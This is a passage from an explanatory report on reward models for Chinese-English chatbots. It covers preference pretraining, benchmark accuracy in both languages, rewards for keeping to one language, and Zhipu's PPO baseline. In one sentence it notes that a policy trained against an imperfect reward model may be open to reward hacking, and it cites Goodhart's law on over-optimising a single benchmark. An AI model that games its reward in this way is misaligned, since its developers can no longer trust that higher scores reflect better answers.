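Moving a score from 0 to 4 adds only 0.02 to the loss, but the penalty grows without limit as the score approaches either end of the range. Zhipu's term penalises every departure from zero, whereas this one barely penalises mid-range scores. It would prevent the shift of 5 in the itinerary example but allow a shift of 1. The laboratory wanted a stable range mainly so that developers could replace one reward model with another without readjusting PPO's settings. The table compares only training with and without system prompts, so it does not show the effect of either change to the loss.

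### Training on rough preferences first

According to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba first trained its reward model on a very large set of comparisons, then fine-tuned it on a higher-quality set, in which annotators had scored answers from Qwen models of several sizes.

Anthropic had introduced this preference pretraining two years earlier. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that a reward model trained this way needs fewer human comparisons and is often more accurate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) built its comparisons for preference pretraining from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia material. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, was ten times as high in that stage as in fine-tuning on human feedback.

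Fine-tuning raised the Qwen reward model's accuracy from 62.7% to 74.8% on Alibaba's test of answers from models without RLHF, and from 61.6% to 69.7% on answers from models that had gone through RLHF. The second result is probably the better guide to policy training, because a policy's answers become more like those of an RLHF model as it trains. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0% on Anthropic's basic helpfulness test and hardly changed on summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics, so the reward model had learned mainly the preferences of Alibaba's annotators.

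*Qwen Technical Report* does not include a reward model trained without the pretraining stage, so these figures do not show what that stage contributed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, later made that comparison in *WorldPM*. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, fine-tuned them on three open preference datasets, and compared them with models that had not been trained on the forum data.

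Pretraining a 72-billion-parameter reward model on forum votes raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 69.9% to 77.2% when it was fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons, and from 79.4% to 83.0% when it was fine-tuned on about 800,000. Accuracy in predicting people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, rose by 1.9 points with the smaller dataset and 0.8 with the larger. Forum votes thus seem most useful to developers with few annotated comparisons, although the datasets also differ in quality.

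Forum pretraining of the reward model also improved the policy trained with it. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, one with and one without the forum stage, and used each to train the same 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The policy trained with the forum-pretrained reward model scored 78.1 on Alibaba's creative writing test, compared with 73.5 for the other, and 64.5 on its coding test, compared with 56.6.

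### What 65% accuracy means

Hou and colleagues tested ChatGLM's reward models on pairs of answers to tasks from their human evaluation, with carefully checked labels. The 6-billion-parameter model gave the preferred answer the higher score in 59% of pairs and the 32-billion-parameter model in 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They consider these results comparable to the accuracy of about 64% that they cite for Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter reward model. But Meta used its own test set, and accuracy depends heavily on how similar the answers in each pair are, so the figures do not establish that the ChatGLM and Llama 2 reward models are equally good.

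ChatGLM's reward models reached only 64% and 68% accuracy on their training pairs. This was little better than their accuracy on new pairs, so overfitting explains little of the problem. The labels may have been inconsistent, or the reward models may not have learned what the annotators' preferences were based on.

Even so, a reward model that is right 65% of the time can improve a policy, because training combines its scores over many prompts. Suppose the policy can answer in either of two styles, one of which is always better, and the reward model scores the better style higher on 65% of prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, the better style scores higher about 650 times, so training shifts the policy towards it overall. The reward model may also make more of its errors on pairs of answers that are similar in quality, where choosing the wrong one does less harm.

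The argument fails if the errors have a common cause. For example, if the reward model consistently overrates long answers, more prompts will strengthen that bias. The reward model may also be much more accurate on some tasks than on others. In Zhipu's human evaluation, training improved creative writing far more than mathematics, and Hou and colleagues say the reward model had difficulty finding errors in code. They do not publish its accuracy for each task.

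The 65% figure also does not show how much the reward model could improve, because Zhipu reports no rate of agreement between annotators. The simple model of annotator error used earlier gives an estimate of how often the reward model picks the truly better answer, assuming that its errors are unrelated to the annotators'. A measured accuracy of 65% means that the reward model is right about 67% of the time if two annotators agree 90% of the time, about 74% if they agree 70% of the time, and about 97% if they agree only 55% of the time. The careful checking of the test labels makes the last case unlikely, but it does not establish the actual rate of agreement.

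### Larger reward models and better data

Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that accuracy on CheemsBench rose substantially with size. It also rose with the number of training pairs. Hou and colleagues took the gain of 6 points between their two models as a sign that scaling has limited benefits, but two sizes are little evidence for a limit. Wen and colleagues found no significant difference between starting from a base model and starting from one already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this choice may matter less than the size of the model. Zhipu and Shanghai AI Laboratory started from the SFT model, while Alibaba started its first Qwen reward model from the base model.

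The results do not necessarily conflict. Wen and colleagues tested a range of sizes that begins much lower, and their algorithm had merged answers on which annotators contradicted one another, removing some of the disputed pairs that no reward model can predict reliably.

Wang and colleagues found that the effect of scale depends on the type of test. On tests using answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, models of all sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, improved steadily as they trained on more forum data. On tests with objectively right or wrong answers, the smallest model did not improve on any, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some, and the largest improved on all. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help at any size, and the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters performed about equally well.

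The researchers suspect that noisy labels and a preference for certain styles are partly responsible. As the forum models trained on more data, their choices depended less on length and formatting, while GPT-4 as a judge and visitors to Chatbot Arena often favour longer or more heavily formatted answers. After they corrected for style, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still did not help. Even after fine-tuning, the largest models predicted only 65% to 69% of the choices on Chatbot Arena. ChatGLM's 65% is therefore not unusually low for predicting people's overall preferences, although its test set was different.

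With better data, a reward model can match much larger ones. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and selected 26 million for training. Annotators first checked a small set using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After each round, the team tested a reward model on the human labels and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs, and reward models trained on these helped select the rest without further human work.

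Skywork's reward models, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. The 1.7-billion-parameter model outscored the best earlier open reward model in Skywork's comparison, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Larger Skywork models trained on the same data scored higher, though each doubling in size added less.

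Liu and colleagues used only the plain Bradley-Terry loss. When they compared several reward models derived from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, every version with a modified loss averaged lower on the benchmarks than their own earlier model. They limit this finding to that group of models. It is also little evidence for or against the terms that Zhipu, Baichuan and Shanghai AI Laboratory added, because the benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model correctly orders answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave that order unchanged, but it could still disturb the training of a policy that receives the scores as rewards.

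## Chinese and English: reward accuracy and mixed-language answers

A reward model for a Chinese-English chatbot has to judge answers in both languages, but researchers have mostly tested reward models in English. When they translate an English test into Chinese, accuracy usually falls by a few percentage points. Accuracy falls much further on a test originally written in Chinese, though language is only part of the reason. Annotators mark down answers that mix the two languages, but there is some evidence that mixing helps a model reason.

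### How CheemsBench scores a reward model

CheemsBench, the Chinese benchmark labelled by Xiaohongshu's annotators, has two parts. One contains 1,146 prompts from open datasets on subjects such as code, mathematics, school examinations and safety, and the other contains 1,346 instructions from real users. The answers come from models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1.

Wen and colleagues measure a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs it orders correctly, and its exact match, which is the share of prompts where it orders every pair correctly. If annotators rank five answers A, B, C, D, E and the reward model swaps only D and E, it orders nine of the ten pairs correctly. Its accuracy on that prompt is 90%, but the prompt fails exact match. Random scoring would give an accuracy of 50% but would put five answers in the right order only once in 120 prompts.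 The researchers calculate both measures for each category of prompt and then average the categories, so a small category counts as much as a large one.

The table shows accuracy for some of the models they tested, along with each model's score on RewardBench, the English benchmark.

| Reward model | RewardBench (English) | CheemsBench, open prompts | CheemsBench, user instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
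| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.938 | 0.754 | 0.748 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.929 | 0.722 | 0.696 |
| CheemsRM | 0.919 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.902 | 0.714 | 0.652 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 0.884 | 0.471 | 0.480 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.700 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.633 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an earlier model from Skywork AI, had the best overall CheemsBench score of any outside model, but its accuracy there was 18 to 19 points below its RewardBench score. It got every pair right for 33% of the open prompts and 31% of the user instructions. CheemsRM, which Wen and colleagues trained on their own Chinese preference data, did so for 51% and 43%.

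### Why the gap is not only about language

RewardBench and CheemsBench differ in more than language. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best reward models already exceed 95% on it. GPT-4 chose the preferred answer for some of the hard chat prompts, which makes those labels questionable and favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's judgements. CheemsBench compares five answers from ordinary chat models, and its annotators often disagreed about them.

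Skywork's model also did less well on other English tests, so a high RewardBench score can fail to carry over even within English. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested reward models on four chat models' answers to questions about knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions. Depending on which chat model wrote the answers, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored between 0.52 and 0.56, and InternLM2-20B-Reward scored between 0.60 and 0.65. Skywork's model had scored higher than InternLM2's on RewardBench.

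CheemsRM's lead in Chinese is also partly a home advantage, because it learned partly from labels made to the benchmark's own standards.

Still, a harder test cannot explain every result. GRM-Gemma2-2B scored 0.884 in English but did slightly worse than guessing in Chinese, while RM-Gemma-2B scored 0.654 in English and did nearly as well in Chinese. Greater difficulty alone should not have reversed their order so completely on CheemsBench. GRM-Gemma2-2B may have learned to recognise good answers by features specific to English, or something may have gone wrong in running it on Chinese text. Wen and colleagues do not explain the result.

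Coming from a Chinese developer also does not seem to be enough to make a reward model accurate in Chinese. InternLM2-20B-Reward, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, was less accurate on CheemsBench than RM-Mistral-7B, a smaller model built on one from the French company Mistral.

The leading reward models did best on reasoning tasks, where answers are more clearly right or wrong, and did poorly on users' instructions that involve understanding a text. Wen and colleagues also found that most reward models were less accurate on users' instructions than on open prompts, probably because open prompts are more like reward models' training data.

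### The same test in both languages

A translated benchmark gives a better estimate of the effect of language, because the prompts and answers have the same content in every language. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. They checked the translations and removed prompts that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Each language has 2,869 pairs, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

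All the reward models Gureja and colleagues tested did worse on average in the other languages than in English. Language models that compare the answers in words lost 3% on average, while reward models that output a score and models trained with DPO each lost more than 8%. Gureja and colleagues do not report the loss for Chinese alone, but it can be estimated for the ten best models. They give each model's loss in each of the four categories, averaged over all the languages. Averaging these four losses and adjusting for how far the model's Chinese score is above or below its average score gives its approximate loss in Chinese.

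| Model | Average score, all languages | Chinese score | Estimated loss from English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5 | 83.1 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 79.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6 | 75.3 | 4.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 79.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.5 | 76.1 | 5.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.5 | 72.0 | 6.2 |

Over all ten models, the estimated loss ranges from about 1.5 to 7 points and averages 4.5. Wen and colleagues also tested one of these models, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on CheemsBench is 21 to 23 points below its RewardBench score, but translating RewardBench into Chinese seems to have lowered its score by only about 7 points, so most of the gap probably comes from other differences between the two benchmarks. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the four categories count equally. It also implies an English score of about 86 for this model,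 whereas Wen and colleagues list 92.9, so the two teams probably scored RewardBench differently.

Some of the estimated loss may also come from the translation. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker translation system, scores fell by 1 to 3 points. A poor translation can introduce an error into the better answer or hide one in the worse answer, which may make the original label wrong. Native speakers checked the preference labels only in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, so there is no agreement figure for Chinese. In those three languages, they agreed with the original label in 80% to 87% of cases at first, and in 94% to 98% after the researchers removed or corrected faulty examples.

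Reward models are not always less accurate on Chinese text. Gureja and colleagues also tested whether the models could pick the better of two translations, using scores from human translators as the standard. The ten best models on this task were all more accurate on translations from English into Chinese than on translations from Chinese into English. GPT-4o, for example, chose correctly in 98% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones for translations into Chinese, compared with 91% and 77% for translations into English. Each figure is based on only 100 pairs, and the translations into Chinese may have differed more in quality, which would make the better one easier to pick.

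A translated benchmark also leaves out much of what users in China ask about. M-RewardBench has questions about Chinese law, history or manners only if the English original had them, and Gureja and colleagues say that it does not explicitly test cultural preferences. A reward model could score well on it and still misjudge answers that depend on Chinese customs, such as a wedding toast.

### Learning Chinese preferences from English data

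Xiaohongshu's researchers tested how well reward models trained on English data, including datasets that Baichuan borrowed, judge Chinese answers. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on each dataset separately and measured its accuracy on CheemsBench.

| Training data | Language | Open prompts | User instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | English | 0.768 | 0.748 |
| Skywork | English | 0.757 | 0.749 |
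| HH-RLHF | English | 0.753 | 0.740 |
| MathPreference | English | 0.566 | 0.502 |
| Huozi | Chinese | 0.728 | 0.682 |
| HH-RLHF-cn | Chinese | 0.704 | 0.646 |
| Zhihu | Chinese | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| CheemsPreference, human labels only | Chinese | 0.852 | 0.823 |

UltraFeedback, the best English dataset on open prompts, beat Huozi, the best existing Chinese one, by 4 points on open prompts and nearly 7 on users' instructions. Its accuracy was well above chance on both, so a reward model can learn a good deal about Chinese answers from English comparisons. The starting model probably helps, since Alibaba trained it on large amounts of both languages. It may represent a Chinese answer and its English equivalent similarly enough for a preference learned in one language to apply in the other.

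The datasets differ in size, subject and care of labelling, and these differences seem to matter more than language, so the result doesn't show that English is better for preference data. A reward model trained on Zhihu, a set of about 3,000 comparisons from a Chinese question-and-answer site, did no better than guessing, but neither did one trained on the English MathPreference when tested on users' instructions. The human-labelled Chinese data in CheemsPreference did far better than any of the English sets, although it had the advantage of sharing CheemsBench's labelling standards.

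HH-RLHF and its Chinese version come closest to a controlled comparison. The reward model trained on the English version was 5 points more accurate on open prompts and 9 points more accurate on users' instructions, even though the test was in Chinese. If the Chinese version is a translation, its errors may have blurred the differences between good and bad answers enough to outweigh any benefit from training in the language of the test. Wen and colleagues do not describe how the Chinese version was made or whether it contains the same comparisons, so they cannot separate the effect of translation from that of size or selection. An experiment could isolate the effect of translation by having bilingual annotators compare the same answers in professional translations, then training one reward model on each language.

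Preferences also seem to transfer from Chinese to English. CheemsRM was trained on Chinese comparisons alone, yet it scored 0.919 on RewardBench, 2 points below Skywork's model. This suggests that a company like Baichuan could use Chinese annotations to improve judgements of English answers too, at least on tasks like those in RewardBench. Many of those tasks involve reasoning, code and safety, where the standard for a good answer may differ little between languages.

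A developer can also avoid relying on transfer by training a separate reward model for each language. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University and ByteDance released one Chinese and one English reward model. They say that both generalise well across chat models, so other developers need not collect new preference data for each chat model. This claim does not cover judging answers in a different language.

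Training a separate reward model for each language lets each model learn the standards of that language's annotators. But each model learns from only part of the data, which matters most for the language with fewer comparisons, and the two models' scores have no common scale. A policy trained on both could receive higher rewards for answers in one language just because that language's reward model gives higher scores. Subtracting the score of a stored answer to the same prompt, as Zhipu does, would remove any constant difference between the two models' scores. It is also unclear which model should judge an answer that mixes Chinese and English.

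### Judging creative writing

Differences between languages may matter more where there is no right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts. Two writing instructors adapted the Chinese prompts to Chinese conventions instead of translating them, but kept their structure similar to that of the English prompts.

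Twenty language models wrote five texts for each prompt. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, so that a reward model could not succeed by spotting mistakes. Four annotators then scored the remaining English texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and seven native Mandarin speakers did the same for the Chinese texts. The researchers included a pair of texts in the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

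| Reward model | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The RM-R1 models are generative reward models, while the other two output only a score. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which did very well on RewardBench, chose correctly for 51.2% of the Chinese pairs. Its English results are almost identical in each genre to those of another reward model, AceMath-7B, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

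*Beyond Correctness* reports 81.8% accuracy for generative reward models and 52.7% for those that only output a score. However, 81.8% is the best generative model's result in English, while 52.7% is an average over four models and both languages. The three generative models average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. Both averages are still above 52.7%, but most of the advantage comes from one model. The text also gives the best Chinese result as 64.5%, but the detailed results show 73.3%.

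Four of the five models in the table were less accurate in Chinese, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language either, because the prompts, texts and annotators all differed. Bilingual experts compared the scoring standards on only a sample of pairs. Length may also have contributed. The researchers say they matched the two texts in each pair for length, but the preferred English texts vary about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so some pairs cannot have been closely matched.

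The results for single genres are even less reliable. Accuracy on Chinese poetry ranges from 18% to 90% across models, but nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that the test has only about 11 pairs. With so few pairs, random guessing could easily produce a score of 30% or 70%.

### Which benchmark predicts better answers

Developers care about reward accuracy because they want better answers from the chat model, so Wen and colleagues tested which benchmarks best predict the quality of the answers a reward model selects. They used best-of-32 sampling, in which a chat model writes 32 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If people judge that 10 of the 32 answers beat a reference answer, a random choice would win about 31% of the time, and a good reward model's choice should win more often.

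The researchers had Qwen2-72B-Instruct write 32 answers to each of 87 Chinese instructions that do not appear in CheemsBench. Annotators judged whether each answer was better than a fixed reference answer from the same model. The researchers could then calculate a win rate for any reward model without further human judging, and they did so for 26 open reward models. They also ran best-of-32 on MT-bench, an English test of two-turn conversations, and on its Chinese counterpart, with GPT-4o judging the selected answers.

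They then compared how well each benchmark predicted the 26 models' results. CheemsBench scores correlated more strongly with the results than scores from the English benchmarks RewardBench and RMB did, on both the English conversations and the Chinese tasks. When GPT-4o's labels replaced the human ones, CheemsBench predicted the results less well.

CheemsBench is entirely in Chinese but also predicts English results, which suggests that its language is not the main reason it works. Comparing five answers per prompt may help, because best-of-32 also requires a reward model to find the best of many answers, not just the better of two. Human labelling also seems to help, even where GPT-4o was the judge. The result for the 87 Chinese instructions is less independent, since Xiaohongshu's annotators may have applied the same standards there as in the benchmark.

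Choosing among answers from an unchanged chat model is also an easier test of a reward model than training a policy with it, so one that does well in best-of-32 could still be open to reward hacking.

Alibaba has likewise warned against relying on one benchmark. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the company tested its 72-billion-parameter reward model and three others on RewardBench, RMB, a third benchmark and an internal test of Chinese human preferences. Its model came first on the Chinese test and one of the benchmarks, and second on RMB. The developers concluded that optimising a reward model too hard for one benchmark may make it worse on others and may harm the chat model trained with it. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Alibaba collected the Chinese test itself, so outsiders cannot easily check its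 model's first place there.

### Mixed-language answers in preference data

A reward model that is accurate in both Chinese and English must still score answers that mix them. Zhipu's guidelines treat unexpected mixing like a grammatical error. Hou and colleagues argue that an answer that is not fluent cannot meet the user's needs, so mixing counts against its helpfulness. But Zhipu's labels record only overall preferences, so the reward model had to learn from whole answers how much to penalize mixing.

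Xiaohongshu's team noticed that some open models, especially in the Llama series, often switched languages in Chinese answers or produced garbled text. Wen and colleagues suggest that these models had seen too little Chinese in training and had a token vocabulary poorly suited to it. For CheemsBench, annotators discarded answers with long meaningless passages but kept those with minor language mixing that did not obscure the meaning, so the benchmark can test how reward models handle it.

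The team used automatic rules to remove training answers with too many non-Chinese characters. They accepted that the rules would also remove some good answers about mathematics and code, which contain Latin letters and symbols. CheemsRM's training data therefore included few heavily mixed answers, and the model may not score them reliably. This could matter when developers use CheemsRM to train a policy, which may start to produce such answers even if the original chat model rarely did.

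The word "unexpected" in Zhipu's guidelines is important because users expect English in some answers. Chinese programmers normally write "Python" in Latin letters, and someone who asks for help with an English cover letter wants English text. A reward model that penalised every English word would train the policy to give worse answers to such requests.

### A reward for keeping to one language

Mixing became more noticeable when developers began to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. With such rewards, a model earns the same for a correct solution whether it reasons in one language or two. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward when it trained DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model of January 2025:

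R_language = (number of words in the target language) / (total number of words).

DeepSeek applies the formula to the model's reasoning and adds the result to the accuracy reward. Suppose a user asks a question in Chinese and the model writes 400 words of reasoning, 380 in Chinese and 20 in English. The language reward is 0.95. If the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer brings the total to 1.95. If the reasoning were entirely in Chinese, the total would be 2 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

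GRPO would compare these three rewards with their average, 1.65. Training makes both correct solutions more likely, and the one entirely in Chinese slightly more so. A few English words lower the reward much less than a wrong answer does. But when every solution in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by language, so training discourages mixing. The model may then also mix less on harder problems, where mixing might have helped. A correct solution entirely in English to a Chinese question earns 1, no more than a wrong solution in Chinese.

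The formula treats a useful technical term the same as a careless switch, since both count as words in the wrong language. Its result also depends on how a developer counts words in Chinese, which is written without spaces between them, and on whether equations and code count.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that DeepSeek found rewarding R1 for reasoning in one language made it somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find such reasoning easier to read.

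### Whether mixing helps a model reason

Li and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether mixing languages is useful or just untidy. They gave models the 500 problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, in both English and Chinese, and counted how often the models switched between the two languages, ignoring mathematical notation. The table shows the results for the Chinese problems.

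| Model | Training after pretraining | Solutions with mixing | Average switches per problem | Share of tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Checkable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Checkable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
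| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Checkable rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Checkable and language-consistency rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

All of these models mixed languages in fewer than 1% of their solutions to English problems. Almost all the switching is therefore from Chinese into English, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that English remains the preferred language for reasoning.

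Among the Qwen models, language mixing fell after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, then rose sharply in the models trained with checkable rewards. This fits with annotators' preferences, since people write example answers mostly in one language and favour such answers in comparisons, while a program that checks the final result scores it regardless of language. Li and colleagues also followed a small model through training with checkable rewards and found that its mixing increased. Among several solutions to the same problem, mixed ones tended to receive higher rewards, so GRPO reinforced them. Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary because the published models differ in more than one stage of training.

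DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in more solutions than R1-Zero, which had no language-consistency reward. This contradicts DeepSeek's own account, and Li and colleagues suggest the reason may be that they generated answers by always taking the most likely token. Although R1 switched languages more often, a smaller share of its tokens was in English, 0.38% compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero. The language-consistency reward depends on the share of words in the target language, not on the number of switches, so R1 may have learned to keep its switches short.

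The researchers found that QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, often switched languages for a single phrase. For example, it wrote in Chinese that division by zero is "undefined" but used the English word. The usual Chinese equivalents can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined", and each takes two tokens, while the English word takes one. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for set phrases such as "Final Answer". When it got stuck, it sometimes switched entirely to English, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

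Li and colleagues tested whether mixing affects accuracy by blocking English words while the model solved the Chinese problems, so it had to continue in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. A drop this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0017).

The opposite happened on fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, where the model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that it had seen many such questions in Chinese during pretraining, and that its tendency to switch to English meant it was not using its stronger language. They also mention an earlier study of a smaller model that found mixing languages harmed reasoning on logic puzzles.

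The MATH500 experiment may overstate the benefit of mixing languages. Blocking a word just as a model is about to write it forces the model into a less likely continuation, which can lower accuracy in any language, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained to reason in Chinese from the start might have worded the same step well in Chinese and lost less accuracy.

They also tried to encourage only useful language switches. They trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch would help, harm or make no difference, then used its predictions to block some switches and force others. Averaged over five ways of dividing the problems between training and testing, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.0) and 2.9 points on the Gaokao questions (standard deviation 2.1). On the Gaokao questions, a direct measure of how useful the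 predictions were was close to zero, so it is doubtful that they caused the improvement. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the best gain was 3.3 points, or one problem.

All these experiments concern mathematics, and those that changed how the model switched languages used only QwQ-32B-Preview. They are reasonable evidence that blocking mixing in a model that already mixes languages can reduce accuracy, but not that a developer should encourage mixing. They also do not conflict with the judgements of Zhipu's annotators, who objected to mixing in the answers that users read. A developer could allow mixing in the reasoning and penalise it only in the final answer. Users who read only one of the languages would then find the reasoning harder to follow, and Li and colleagues do not test how much accuracy this approach would preserve.

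## Optimising the chat model and keeping its earlier abilities

A reward model's scores vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, and some faults in an answer hardly change its score. Both weaknesses affect the policy. Zhipu dealt with the uneven scores by comparing each new answer with a stored one. When preference training made ChatGLM lose some of the SFT model's abilities, the team mixed human-written examples back in. Baichuan found that a similar remedy undid some of its other work.

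### One training step at Zhipu

Before training, Hou and colleagues removed prompts that offered the policy little to learn. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team dropped the prompt if the variance of the scores was below a threshold. They publish neither the number of answers nor the threshold. Suppose four answers to a question about the capital of France score 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0, and four Beijing itineraries score 3.0, 1.0, 2.5 and 0.5. The variances are 0.0025 and 1.06, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove the question about France and keep the itinerary request.

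The filter depends on the reward model's accuracy. If one of four programs works and the reward model misses the bugs in the other three, the scores may be nearly equal, and the filter would then remove a prompt the policy could have learned a lot from. The team also filtered before training, so a prompt that produced varied answers at the start may later produce uniformly good ones.

For each remaining prompt, a training step works like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

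1. The policy writes a new answer, and the reward model scores it at 1.2.
2. The training program subtracts the score of a reference answer, which the model wrote before training. If that answer scored 0.7, the difference is 0.5.
3. The program applies the KL penalty. If the policy is twice as likely as the SFT model to write the new answer, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the reward falls to 0.43.
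4. PPO compares this reward with its value estimate. If the estimate was 0.2, the answer did better than expected by 0.23, so the update makes its tokens more likely.

PPO also limits how much one update can change the model. For each token, it divides the new probability by the probability when the token was generated, and it stops rewarding further increases once this ratio passes a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 earns no extra reward for rising above 0.12. Hou and colleagues do not give their ceiling. Zhipu later used 1.28 when training GLM-5 on reasoning problems.

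ChatGLM's PPO training ran for 600 to 800 iterations, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both the policy and the value model.

### What the reference baseline corrects

With the reference baseline, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where y_ref is the stored answer. Take an easy prompt that asks for a short poem and a hard one that poses a mathematics problem. As in the earlier example, the reward model scores poems much higher than solutions. This time the policy writes a worse poem than the stored one and a better solution.

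| Prompt | Score of stored answer | Score of new answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem (easy) | 6.2 | 5.2 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics problem (hard) | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.0 |

Without the baseline, the worse poem scores 5.2 and the better solution 1.2. PPO's value estimate should correct for this, but early in training the value model has not yet learned how scores differ between tasks. If it predicts 3 for both prompts, the poem appears to be 2.2 better than expected and the solution 1.8 worse, so the update makes the worse poem more likely and the better solution less likely. With the baseline, a value estimate of zero is roughly right for every prompt at the start of training, because the new answers are then about as good as the stored ones.

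The baseline's benefit should shrink as the value model learns. Subtracting the same number from the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change which answer is best, so the baseline mainly makes training less erratic without changing its goal. Hou and colleagues also argue that it suits the reward model, which learned to compare answers rather than score them individually. They report that with the baseline they no longer needed to normalise rewards, a common way to keep PPO stable.

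A single stored answer can be a poor standard, though. If it is unusually bad, most new answers will seem like improvements, and the value model has to correct for that too.

### A puzzling test of the baseline

To test the baseline, Hou and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM with and without it, keeping the other settings the same. The reward rose similarly in both runs, but with the baseline it started near zero, which they say helped to stabilise training. They saw the same effect in the training loss.

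Their account of the KL divergence is harder to follow. They write that, "as expected", it rose much less in the run without the baseline, so that run stayed closer to the SFT model. Read literally, this is evidence against using the baseline, since the run without it improved its reward similarly with less drift. Yet they list the baseline among their main lessons because it made training substantially more stable.

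The sentence may name the wrong run, because "as expected" makes more sense if Hou and colleagues thought the baseline would limit drift. If the sentence is correct, the baseline could still have made training smoother, since a policy can change steadily and still end up far from where it started. Hou and colleagues give no numerical measure of stability, such as the spread of the loss or the number of failed runs, and do not compare the two policies' answers. The reasoning about the value model therefore supports the baseline better than this experiment does.

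### Abilities that ChatGLM lost

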